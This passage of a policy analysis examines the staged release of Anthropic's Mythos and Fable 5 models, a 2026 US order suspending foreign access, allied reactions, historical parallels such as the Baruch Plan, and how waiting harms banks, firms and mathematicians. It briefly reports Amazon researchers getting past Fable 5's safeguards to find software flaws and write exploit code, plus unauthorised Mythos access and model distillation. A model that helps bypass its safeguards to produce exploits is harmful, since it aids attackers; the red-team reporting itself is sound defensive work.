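|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan | Few limits |
| 2 | Most of the world, including Poland, Israel and Switzerland | National caps, with exceptions for approved data centres |
| 3 | Countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia | Almost none |

The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. It did not stop foreigners from using those models on American servers, which is how Glasswing's members use Mythos.

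The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The complaint about relations was reasonable. The rule split the European Union's single market by placing ten members in the top tier and seventeen in the middle one, and Poland was unlikely to welcome a lower rank than its NATO partner Germany. But the tiers were public, so each government knew its tier and could argue for a higher one.

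Two months later, the American think tank CNAS (2025) recommended enforcing export controls more strongly while giving partners better access to useful AI applications. It expected this access to reduce other countries' demand for their own advanced computing power. Events in 2026 unintentionally tested this advice.

### Europe asks for Mythos

European officials soon wanted the model that Glasswing's first members had. In late April, Germany's central bank urged the European Union to demand access, because banks could not otherwise test their systems against the attacks such a model makes possible. The European Central Bank held calls with banks' chief risk officers. On 4 May, when no European government had the model, euro-area finance ministers discussed the problem in Brussels, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*.

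The White House was an obstacle as well as Anthropic. It had spent weeks blocking Anthropic's proposal to admit about 70 more organisations. Officials feared misuse and thought that the secure facilities and monitoring needed for a larger group did not yet exist. They had some grounds for concern, since unauthorised users had got into Mythos soon after its launch. But the US National Security Agency was already using the model, so allies saw the United States using a tool that it would not let them have.

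Not all European regulators wanted immediate access. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, warned that giving Mythos to Swiss banks quickly and broadly could threaten the financial system, because the banks' security teams might be unable to handle everything it found. That worry is plausible, since volunteer maintainers later asked Anthropic to slow down during Glasswing. A bank with ten security engineers may be safer receiving a few findings at a time.

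The European Union was first offered access to Mythos at the end of May. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told the European Commission it would give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA can share what it learns, but it cannot search the private code of every European bank.

### The order of 12 June

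Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern.

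The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave the order in a letter. According to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn, Anthropic would need a licence to export the models anywhere, or to let a foreign national in the United States use them, and could face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law's power over emerging technologies, which an export control expert said the Commerce Department had never used. Other experts doubted that the power applied, because customers use these models remotely and the export regulations do not cover remote access.

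CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available, so Glasswing's foreign members should still have been able to use Mythos Preview.

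#### Why the government acted

Published accounts give three different reasons for the order. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* says the government was concerned about access to Mythos by a group linked to China.

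All three could be true, but they call for different responses. A developer can respond to a bypass with better safeguards, to a risk of diversion with closer checks on customers, and to an intrusion with stronger security. None of the three problems obviously requires cutting off a British hospital that uses Fable 5 for paperwork.

An official who had just seen evidence of a bypass, and didn't know how far it went, might still reasonably have wanted a short suspension before investigating further. Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, so a serious bypass could have given ordinary customers hacking abilities that Anthropic meant only for vetted defenders. Officials can undo a suspension within days, unlike an attack that someone has already built.

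Later evidence made the danger look small. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and even Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit. The company had an interest in that result, but anyone with access to the models could repeat the test. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic reports that government testers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

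#### The return in stages

Access returned to American institutions first. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 of them, including large companies and government agencies. The State of AI reported that the permission extended to those institutions' foreign employees. A French engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 at an approved American bank but not at a French bank.

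The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to DW, Lutnick explained in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 generally and Mythos 5 to a few partners |
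| 12 June | The government barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched both models off |
| 26 June | The government allowed Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions |
| 30 June | The government lifted the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide |
| 14 July | Large British banks still had no date for Mythos access |

By Anthropic's own dates, the controls lasted 18 days and Fable 5 was unavailable for almost 19. That is about an eighth of Mythos 5's 21-week lead over open-weight models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the interruption at about two weeks.

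Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5, because Anthropic still had to coordinate their access with the government after the controls ended. By 14 July Anthropic had begun providing it outside the United States, but Seers reported that only a very small number of banks in Britain had access, mainly the British operations of American lenders. A week earlier, the head of one of Britain's largest banks had said that big British lenders still did not know when they would get it.

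By then, 14 weeks had passed since Glasswing began. If finding and fixing a flaw takes 13 weeks, a British bank admitted that day would have finished in week 27, three weeks before the Kimi model's weights were due. The delay would have cut its margin from 17 weeks to three.

### How allies and companies reacted

Within two days, security executives and experts from companies such as Nvidia, Adobe and Google sent an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported more than a hundred. They complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. The complaint was accurate for Mythos 5, though defenders still had older models.

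Many foreign politicians saw the order as proof that their countries depended too heavily on the United States. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

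Calls for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computers under a country's own control, predated the order. The European Commission had published a package of technology laws on 3 June, nine days earlier. The Commission aimed to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and attract €422 billion of investment over a decade, but had not confirmed where the money would come from. Even if the plan succeeds, the new capacity will arrive far too late to help during a head start of 21 or 30 weeks. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the University of Oxford, doubted that Europe should try to match American models, and suggested smaller models and alliances with like-minded countries.

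The order may have done more damage to American exports. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) compares it to Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. After the disclosures, foreign customers looked for alternatives to American technology, and their distrust outlasted the reforms that followed. Kerry argues that the order similarly treated allies as adversaries, while the administration was trying to sell American AI abroad and had brought 24 governments into Pax Silica, its alliance on AI supply chains. In Britain, Harriet Rees, the government's adviser on AI in banking, recommended building relationships with AI companies elsewhere, including in France and China.

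Allies could also shorten everyone's head start if they respond by building open-weight models. On a podcast by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Tom Reed suggested that countries outside the United States could build "fast follower" open models, so that the best open model would no longer be Chinese. Anton Leicht replied that a model four months behind the leaders would put the United States "on a clock for every defensive operation", because terrorists and hostile states could download it too. The United States already faces a similar deadline because of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an allied model would make matters worse only if it arrived sooner or was more capable.

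The dispute also reached the G7 summit at Evian in France. Amodei and Lutnick were due to attend while their negotiations continued, and the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had already cited the episode as a warning about relying on American technology. In November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States did not sign, so the Call does nothing to prevent another order like the one in June.

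### Staging, or the power to cut off access?

Europeans had two grievances in 2026. They were waiting for a model that Americans already had, and then they lost one they were already using. We can separate the causes by imagining each one removed in turn.

| Dispute | If Anthropic had released the model to everyone | If the US government could not have restricted foreign access |
|---|---|---|
| European banks lacked Mythos Preview in spring | No wait for access | Probably a shorter wait, because Anthropic wanted to add members |
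| Fable 5 disappeared in June | The same result, because it was already generally available | No interruption |
| British banks lacked Mythos 5 in July | No wait, unless the government intervened | Probably a shorter wait |

Staging caused much of the resentment in spring. Before the June order, Kerry heard foreign diplomats complain that Glasswing had at first been limited to Americans. But staging did not cause the June crisis, because Fable 5 had become generally available three days earlier. The most serious breach with allies happened because one government could cut off access without notice, and it could have done so just as easily if the same hosted model had been released rapidly.

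But staging is partly tied to that power. A developer can release a model in waves only if it keeps control of who uses it, and a government that controls the developer can then use the same means to restrict access. Anthropic's warnings about the hacking abilities of Mythos may also have made officials quicker to intervene.

A narrower order could have avoided much of the damage by exempting vetted partners in allied countries. The Diffusion Rule had distinguished Britain from China, while the June order treated their citizens alike. Anthropic could not sort hundreds of millions of Fable 5 users by nationality in one evening, but it knew every organisation in Glasswing, so it could easily have applied such an exemption on the first day. Staging makes it easier to protect allies in this way because the developer already has a list of its partners.

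Officials could also agree in advance on what justifies a suspension. After the June order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating the severity of a bypass. The scale measures how much capability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass would have scored very low on added capability. Governments would need to check the scores independently, because the companies writing the scale sell the models that a low score would keep on the market.

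Advance notice of a suspension would help customers move their work to another system, but it would also give a hostile user time to finish an attack. A government could suspend suspicious accounts at once and give known allied organisations two weeks' notice. This would not work in every emergency, since a thief may be using a trusted member's account.

Belfield's option of placing weights with licensed organisations in allied countries would go further, because the United States could not use an order to Anthropic to shut down a copy that someone else runs. Moving Anthropic's servers to Europe would not give the same protection, because the company would still have to obey the order. But each extra copy is another target for thieves. To get the weights, an ally would have to convince the United States that it could guard them well enough.

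## Whether promises to widen access can be believed

The fourth premise requires that access widen and that those waiting have reason to expect it. A country waiting for a later wave has only a promise, and the order of 12 June showed that the United States could withdraw even access that foreigners already had. Scholars of international relations would call this a commitment problem, because a leader may make a promise sincerely but no longer want to keep it when the time comes.

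### How a sincere promise can fail

Suppose a leading country promises to share a powerful model with others in a year, so that they keep supplying chipmaking machines and don't build or steal a rival model. During the year, its companies and agencies use the model to win contracts, improve weapons or speed up research. They would lose their advantage if others got access, so they lobby for delay. If the model also helps to build better models, the country's lead grows while the others wait. Meanwhile, the others lose their means of enforcing the promise, because they have already delivered the machines and a late start on a rival model is not much of a threat.

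The following invented figures, in billions of dollars, show how the leader's choice can change.

| When the leader decides | Value of exclusive use | Losses outsiders can inflict in return | Net value of exclusivity | Value of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first wave | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Month 4 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Month 12 | 90 | 20 | 70 | 30 |

Before the first wave, sharing is worth $20 billion more to the leader than exclusivity. By month 12, sharing is worth $40 billion less, so the leader breaks its promise. Outsiders who foresee this will refuse to cooperate from the start, which leaves the leader with $10 billion instead of $30 billion. The leader would therefore benefit from binding itself. It could promise to share before month 4, while it still wants to, or put up something worth at least $40 billion that it would lose if it refused to share.

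The example assumes that the lead grows. In 2026 leads in hacking ability shrank instead, and an open-weight model matched Mythos 5 after about 21 weeks. If imitators had cut the value of exclusive use to $20 billion by month 4, the leader would lose $20 billion by holding out, and sharing would be the obvious choice. Developers also earn more once they can sell to everybody, which helps explain why OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public so soon after its first wave. The problem is much more serious when the AI speeds up AI research, or when a government that sells nothing decides who gets access.

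### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it offered to hand the technology to an international authority in stages. Bernard Baruch, who presented the offer to the United Nations, said that before a country gave up a winning weapon "it must have more than words to reassure it" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He was defending American caution, but the Soviet Union could have raised the same objection to American promises.

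Baruch's offer built on a plan from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. Under the plan, an Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and run all dangerous plants. The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Acheson, 1946) described four steps by which the United States could disclose what it knew.

| Step | What the United States would disclose |
|---|---|
| The United Nations discusses the plan | Enough for other countries to judge whether it could work |
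| Governments set up the Authority | Most of the remaining science |
| The Authority is ready to run industrial plants | The know-how for production |
| The Authority is ready to research explosives | How to build the bomb |

Physical control would pass in a similar order, from raw materials to factories to explosives. The committee set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. It had reason to be careful, since it estimated that even the first disclosure could shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.

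Baruch's changes made the order of steps worse for the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that he wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, with no equivalent American disclosure at that stage. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn Soviet secrets and then abandon the process while losing little. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with: American ignorance of their scientific progress, and of their uranium and thorium. Baruch was asking them to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Soviet critics in *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs for most of the process. Inspectors might also have found the sites that American bombers would need to hit.

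Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they would consider measures to ensure compliance only after that. The United States would have had to disarm relying on a Soviet promise. Neither side changed its position, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained when the commission voted in December, which amounted to a veto.

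A fairer order would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons", according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb as a counterweight to larger Soviet armies. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to defeat the plan. One was that Moscow would have seen any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington as a threat to its survival.

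The episode is therefore weak evidence that badly ordered stages cause failure, but it shows how stages can favour whoever designs them. An allied bank that has to open its networks to American inspectors in spring, in return for a model promised for autumn, faces the same problem as the Soviets on a smaller scale. The developer could make the exchange fairer by providing fixes for the bank's software as the inspections proceed. This is easier with AI than it was with the bomb, because each fix is useful on its own.

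The Americans also overestimated their lead. One of their war plans assumed their nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. A leader that makes this mistake sees less reason to share while it still has something to trade.

### Making a promise expensive to break

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a more extreme version of the problem, which is how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy their independence. They doubt that AI will necessarily give any country that much power, but a rival might attack first if it feared this outcome.

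Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that governments and the people in them change, so evidence of good intentions today may be a poor guide to the intentions of whoever decides later. They then compare four kinds of costly signal. The examples below apply their categories to access.

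| Signal | When the leader pays | Example in a staged rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public promise with a date, which would damage its reputation if it refused |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Paying to train security staff in waiting countries |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Running a support office there every year |
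| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping the promise | A deposit with a neutral third party |

In their game, a leader that may be restrained or aggressive sends a signal, and a rival decides whether to attack before the leader becomes too strong. Sunk and instalment costs don't help the rival tell which kind of leader it faces, because an aggressive leader gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding an early war and so will accept them too. A tied hand or a deposit can work on both kinds, because it changes what the leader wants to do later. The leader must stand to lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking its word, which is why the leader in the example needed $40 billion at stake. Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone would be enough, because American voters may not punish a broken promise to an adversary and foreign governments may no longer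 be able to.

They consider deposits, or escrow, more promising but see three difficulties. If the leader gets the deposit back on a fixed date, it can break its promise the next day. Nobody knows how large the deposit should be. And a sufficiently powerful leader might take it back by force. One partial solution is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. It would keep the chips' computing power, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

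Automatic degradation would go further by locking or destroying some of the leader's own assets if there were credible evidence of a violation. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts power to military data centres after an American first strike. They find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. One danger is a false alarm, which an adversary would have good reason to cause.

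#### What a developer could use now

Promises about access are easier to make credible than promises about national survival, because less is at stake and the wait is shorter. A developer could publish a date for each wave and pay a deposit that goes to the waiting organisations if it misses the date without good cause. It could also adopt an automatic rule, like the one in the Iran agreement, that bars the first wave from newer models until the second wave has the current one. The first wave would then have a reason to want the second admitted, and could still use the current model to finish its repairs.

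These arrangements bind only the developer. The commerce secretary's letter would have overridden any contract Anthropic had signed with a British bank. A deposit is convincing only if it belongs to whoever can break the promise, so for foreign access it would have to come from the US government, perhaps as chips held in allied countries. Patell and Guest themselves think it unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they are not sure it should.

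Some of Patell and Guest's other proposals, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint or giving Congress more say over a first strike, need no new technology. They expect each of these to be too weak alone, though several together might reassure a rival. The more ambitious proposals depend on technology that nobody has yet built. Hardware that stops chips from running certain kinds of AI may take several years to develop. Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, and AI systems that reliably refuse to help conquer another country, even when their operators ask. Rivals would have to verify that these limits worked and that there were no secret systems without them.

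Others are less hopeful. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes hard commitments to share AI's benefits as probably infeasible for technical reasons, leaving only softer ones. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that no realistic commitment can change states' calculations once they believe their survival is at stake. Against this kind of pessimism, Patell and Guest argue that rivals will usually be uncertain. A rival that doubts the United States could ever dominate it, or expects to catch up within a few years, may need only modest reassurance for a limited time.

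### What excluded states can do

States that expect no place in any wave have five main options.

| Response | What it requires | Effect on the head start |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Tolerable losses, or hope of later access | None |
| Imitate | Chips, researchers and time | Ends it once the copy is good enough |
| Steal | A way into the developer's systems, and the skill to use what it takes | Can end it at once |
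| Sabotage | A way to damage data centres or training runs | Can interrupt access and delay the next model |
| Bargain | Something the leader wants | May end the exclusion by agreement |

Most countries will accept a staged rollout because they lack the means to do anything else. They lose little if they receive the repairs others make and general availability follows soon.

Imitation and theft overlap in practice. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges (The Next Web, 2026). Stealing the model's weights would be quicker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that current security cannot stop a determined state from doing so, and that a huge lead is therefore unlikely to last. The thief would still need the expertise to run and improve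 the model.

A state with something to offer can bargain instead. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals that would share AI technology with countries behind the frontier if they joined an agreement. In one, by Trager and others, an international body would certify countries that met its standards, and members would restrict trade in AI with the rest. Bargaining has the same commitment problem unless both sides deliver at the same time.

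#### When a head start could provoke an attack

In Patell and Guest's model, a rival that thinks the leader will turn on it with probability p holds back from war as long as p is no greater than c / V, where c is what the rival loses by fighting now and V is what it loses if the leader does turn on it. The same reasoning applies to milder responses. Suppose a state would lose 100 if the leader turned on it, and could reliably prevent this by building its own model (a loss of 10), by sabotage (40) or by war (90). Building a model is worthwhile once the state puts the chance of betrayal above 10%, sabotage above 40% and war above 90%. Distrust should therefore lead states to build their own models long before it leads them to violence.

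This changes if the state can't imitate or steal the model in time. Export controls and better security protect defenders by delaying imitation, but they also leave a frightened rival with fewer peaceful options. The danger is slight for a hacking model that is a few months ahead, because no country would start a war over it, but it would be much greater if a rival expected the lead to become permanent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that fear of one state gaining a monopoly on power could drive others to preventive action.

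Publicly announcing the first wave makes the lead easier to see and shows excluded states that they were left out deliberately. But rivals may still misjudge its size. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states could both believe they would win a war. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. Even if he is right, a state that wrongly fears losing its deterrent could be quick to attack in a crisis. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short forum post, adds that countries may recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight, which gives them a reason to act early.

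It is somewhat reassuring that the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union during its atomic monopoly, although in that case the leader would have struck to keep its lead. Several generals and intellectuals wanted to attack before the Soviets had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that the public was tired of war, planners expected the Soviets to overrun much of Europe in response, and the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947. It also knew little about where Soviet facilities were, and many officials were complacent about their lead. Zaidi and Dafoe think that more alarming estimates of Soviet progress and better intelligence about targets could have made a strike realistic. With AI, a visible lead might cause similar alarm, and large data centres are hard to hide.

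### Rivals would race under rapid release too

Supporters of staging can answer that rapid release would not stop the race. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so even general availability excludes the most important rival. Countries that can buy a hosted model still depend on its owner. After losing access to Anthropic's models in June, Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI, but the government that restricted Anthropic could also restrict OpenAI. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence makes strategic sense only if states expect it to bring a decisive military advantage. A state that expects this will want to own the strongest model, not rent one released a month earlier.

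This reply is persuasive about China but less so about allies. Britain or Japan might be content to remain customers if they could buy a model on the same day as American companies. Waiting for months gives them a reason to fund an alternative, especially if nobody will tell them when the wait ends. Releasing the weights to everyone would remove the need for a promise, but attackers would have them too.

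## Disruption between those who have the capability and those who wait

Even a developer that keeps every promise to widen access may leave people worse off while they wait for it. The fifth premise compares this harm with the harm that staging avoids. Some of the harm from waiting comes from the access gap, which staging creates, and some from the adoption gap, which would exist anyway.

The access gap caused a harm if the developer could have prevented it by opening the model to everyone on the first day. For example, two clinics might wait six months for a model that can check their software. One employs a security engineer who would have started using it at once, so that clinic loses six months of protection. The other has nobody who could use the model, so earlier access alone would not have helped.

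### Attackers turn to the unprotected

In a simple example, attackers carry out 100 attacks a month on 100 equal banks, so each bank faces one. Twenty banks get early access and protect themselves so well that attackers leave them alone. If the attackers keep up the same total effort, the other 80 banks face an average of 1.25 attacks a month, a quarter more than before. The total number of attacks is unchanged, and the 20 banks' entire gain comes from attacks shifting to the other 80.

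Those still unprotected face more attacks as protection spreads. If a share f of the banks is protected and attackers move all their effort to the rest, each remaining bank faces 1/(1 − f) times as many attacks as it did at the start.

| Banks that attackers avoid | Monthly attacks on each other bank |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 2 |
| 80 | 5 |
| 90 | 10 |

Widening access therefore helps the banks that can use the model but increases attacks on the others. Suppose 30 of the 80 waiting banks have no staff who could run it. When the developer opens access to everyone, the other 50 protect themselves, and attacks on each of these 30 rise from 1.25 to 3.3 a month. Under rapid release they would have faced 3.3 a month from the start, so the adoption gap causes the whole increase, and staging spares them from it for a while.

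Real attackers may not behave like this. The example fits a gang that negotiates each ransom by hand, because the gang can deal with only so many victims. But when an automated attack hits every vulnerable system at once, protecting one bank doesn't free up effort to attack another. Cheap AI may make automated attacks more common. Each successful simulated attack by the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro cost only about $42, so attackers may soon be able to afford to attack everyone. Some criminals might also give up when their preferred targets become too hard. If half of the displaced attacks never happened, attacks on the other 80 banks would rise by an eighth instead of a quarter.

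Attackers also need to know which banks to avoid. If they can't tell, they keep wasting a fifth of their effort on the protected banks, and the others face no more attacks than before. This is a reason to keep some members' names secret, as Anthropic did with the organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June. But secrecy makes it harder to check whether the developer chose the members fairly.

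The early banks can more than offset the extra attacks by repairing software that the waiting banks also use. Suppose these repairs stop a share s of the attacks on the waiting banks. Each waiting bank then suffers 1.25 × (1 − s) successful attacks, which is fewer than before if s is more than 20%. With complete displacement, for the waiting banks to be no worse off, the share of attacks that the repairs stop must be at least as large as the share of banks that attackers now avoid. The first premise, that early access helps others, therefore matters even more than it first seemed. If the first wave repairs only its own private systems, everyone else may end up worse off than if nobody had received the model.

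### Customers and skills that outlast the head start

A head start can affect competition long after it ends. Suppose an accounting software company uses early access to win 1,000 customers from a rival. If 10% of those customers leave each year, the company still has more than half of them after six years. If 10% leave each month, as users of a phone app might, more than half are gone after seven months. A few months of exclusive access are therefore most valuable in markets where customers find it hard to switch. The access gap is responsible for the rival's lost customers if the rival could have used the model equally well.

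Early users may also keep an advantage in skill. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* describes a study of one million conversations and business requests from February 2026, in which people who had used Claude for longer got better results. Some of these users may have been more skilled to begin with, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

Practice with older models presumably carries over to newer ones too. A company waiting for Claude Mythos Preview could use Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on sale, and would have missed only what was specific to the stronger model. A company that used no AI would have much more to learn, for reasons unrelated to staging.

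Most American companies still don't seem to use AI. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports Census Bureau survey figures that put AI use at about a quarter of US businesses, but above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Nearly all of these businesses could buy a capable model, so the difference between industries is almost entirely in adoption rather than access. A yes-or-no count also doesn't distinguish a firm that drafts emails with AI from one that has rebuilt its products around it.

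### Work changes first where adoption is fastest

New technologies tend to spread first in a few regions and, within firms, to a few tasks. In its September 2025 Economic Index report, Anthropic found that AI was following this pattern, but faster than earlier technologies had. It also found that businesses connecting Claude to their own software were significantly more likely than consumers to automate tasks. Tasks and wages may therefore change first at firms whose engineers can make these connections. Early access to a new model would speed up these changes only if it could do work that models already on sale could not.

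Waiting for access to a new model can help some workers and hurt others. A translator whose employer doesn't have the model may keep their work for longer, while a freelance translator without it may lose clients to a competitor who has it. The employee benefits from the delay, though probably only briefly. Given Lehr and Restrepo's estimates of how slowly workers change occupations, a delay of a few months would probably postpone most losses without preventing them.

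#### Young mathematicians

Mathematicians at the start of their careers have already had to compete with rapidly improving models. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). Romero (2026) reports the main results in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*.

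| Subject | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with a couple of months earlier | About 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Prospects of a tenured job | 76% harder to get | 7% easier to get |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Almost all the survey's respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI published hundreds of results from an unreleased model. This was the largest single release of AI-generated mathematics, and the same people might have given gloomier answers a week later.

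DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), a Chinese account of the survey, reports that more than 60% of those who used AI in their research paid for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the top ChatGPT subscription, often from a modest stipend. DeepTech attributes this spending mainly to fear of falling behind. Anyone may buy the subscription, so the disadvantage for a student who can't afford it is an adoption gap.

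But even the most expensive subscription didn't include the strongest model. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes OpenAI's announcement that an internal version of Astra, not yet available to customers, had solved ten major open problems. Whoever has the best model first, in this case the developer, can claim results that others would have found a few months later.

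Giving every mathematician the same model would have shared the credit more widely, but it might not have improved morale much. Romero reports that 86 respondents would be very unhappy if AI solved a problem they were working on, and only six would be very happy. Wider access would probably mean that AI solved such problems more often. Much of their distress seems to come from what the models can do, regardless of who can use them.

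People with better tools can choose to share what they gain. In the Monash Lens article *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*, a mathematician describes being overtaken by another researcher, Aluna, who used an OpenAI model and a supercomputing cluster. Aluna's computation took 43 hours and relied on a method that the mathematician's team would have needed months to develop. Instead of publishing alone, Aluna invited the team to write a joint paper. A company competing for customers would have much less reason to share.

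The survey may overstate how unhappy young mathematicians are. It began as a questionnaire for one department and spread from there, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. It also asked about intentions, and Romero accepts that people may not act on them. Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, and many of them, including some incoming graduate students, were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work in the near future.

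### Differences between countries

The broadest figures on AI use come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. In the second quarter of 2026, the world average was 18.8%, according to the Thai newswire InfoQuest (2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%, while France had 49.6% and Thailand 13.4%.

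The United States ranked 21st in AI adoption, with 33.0% of working-age people using it, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). American institutions were the main early users of Mythos and GPT-5.6, yet a larger share of people use AI in France, Spain and Britain than in the United States. The countries that get early access to powerful models can therefore differ from those where AI is most widely used.

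Microsoft also compares the Global North (mostly wealthy industrial countries) with the Global South (mostly poorer ones). The 2025 figures come from Microsoft (2026) and the latest figures come from InfoQuest.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
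| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

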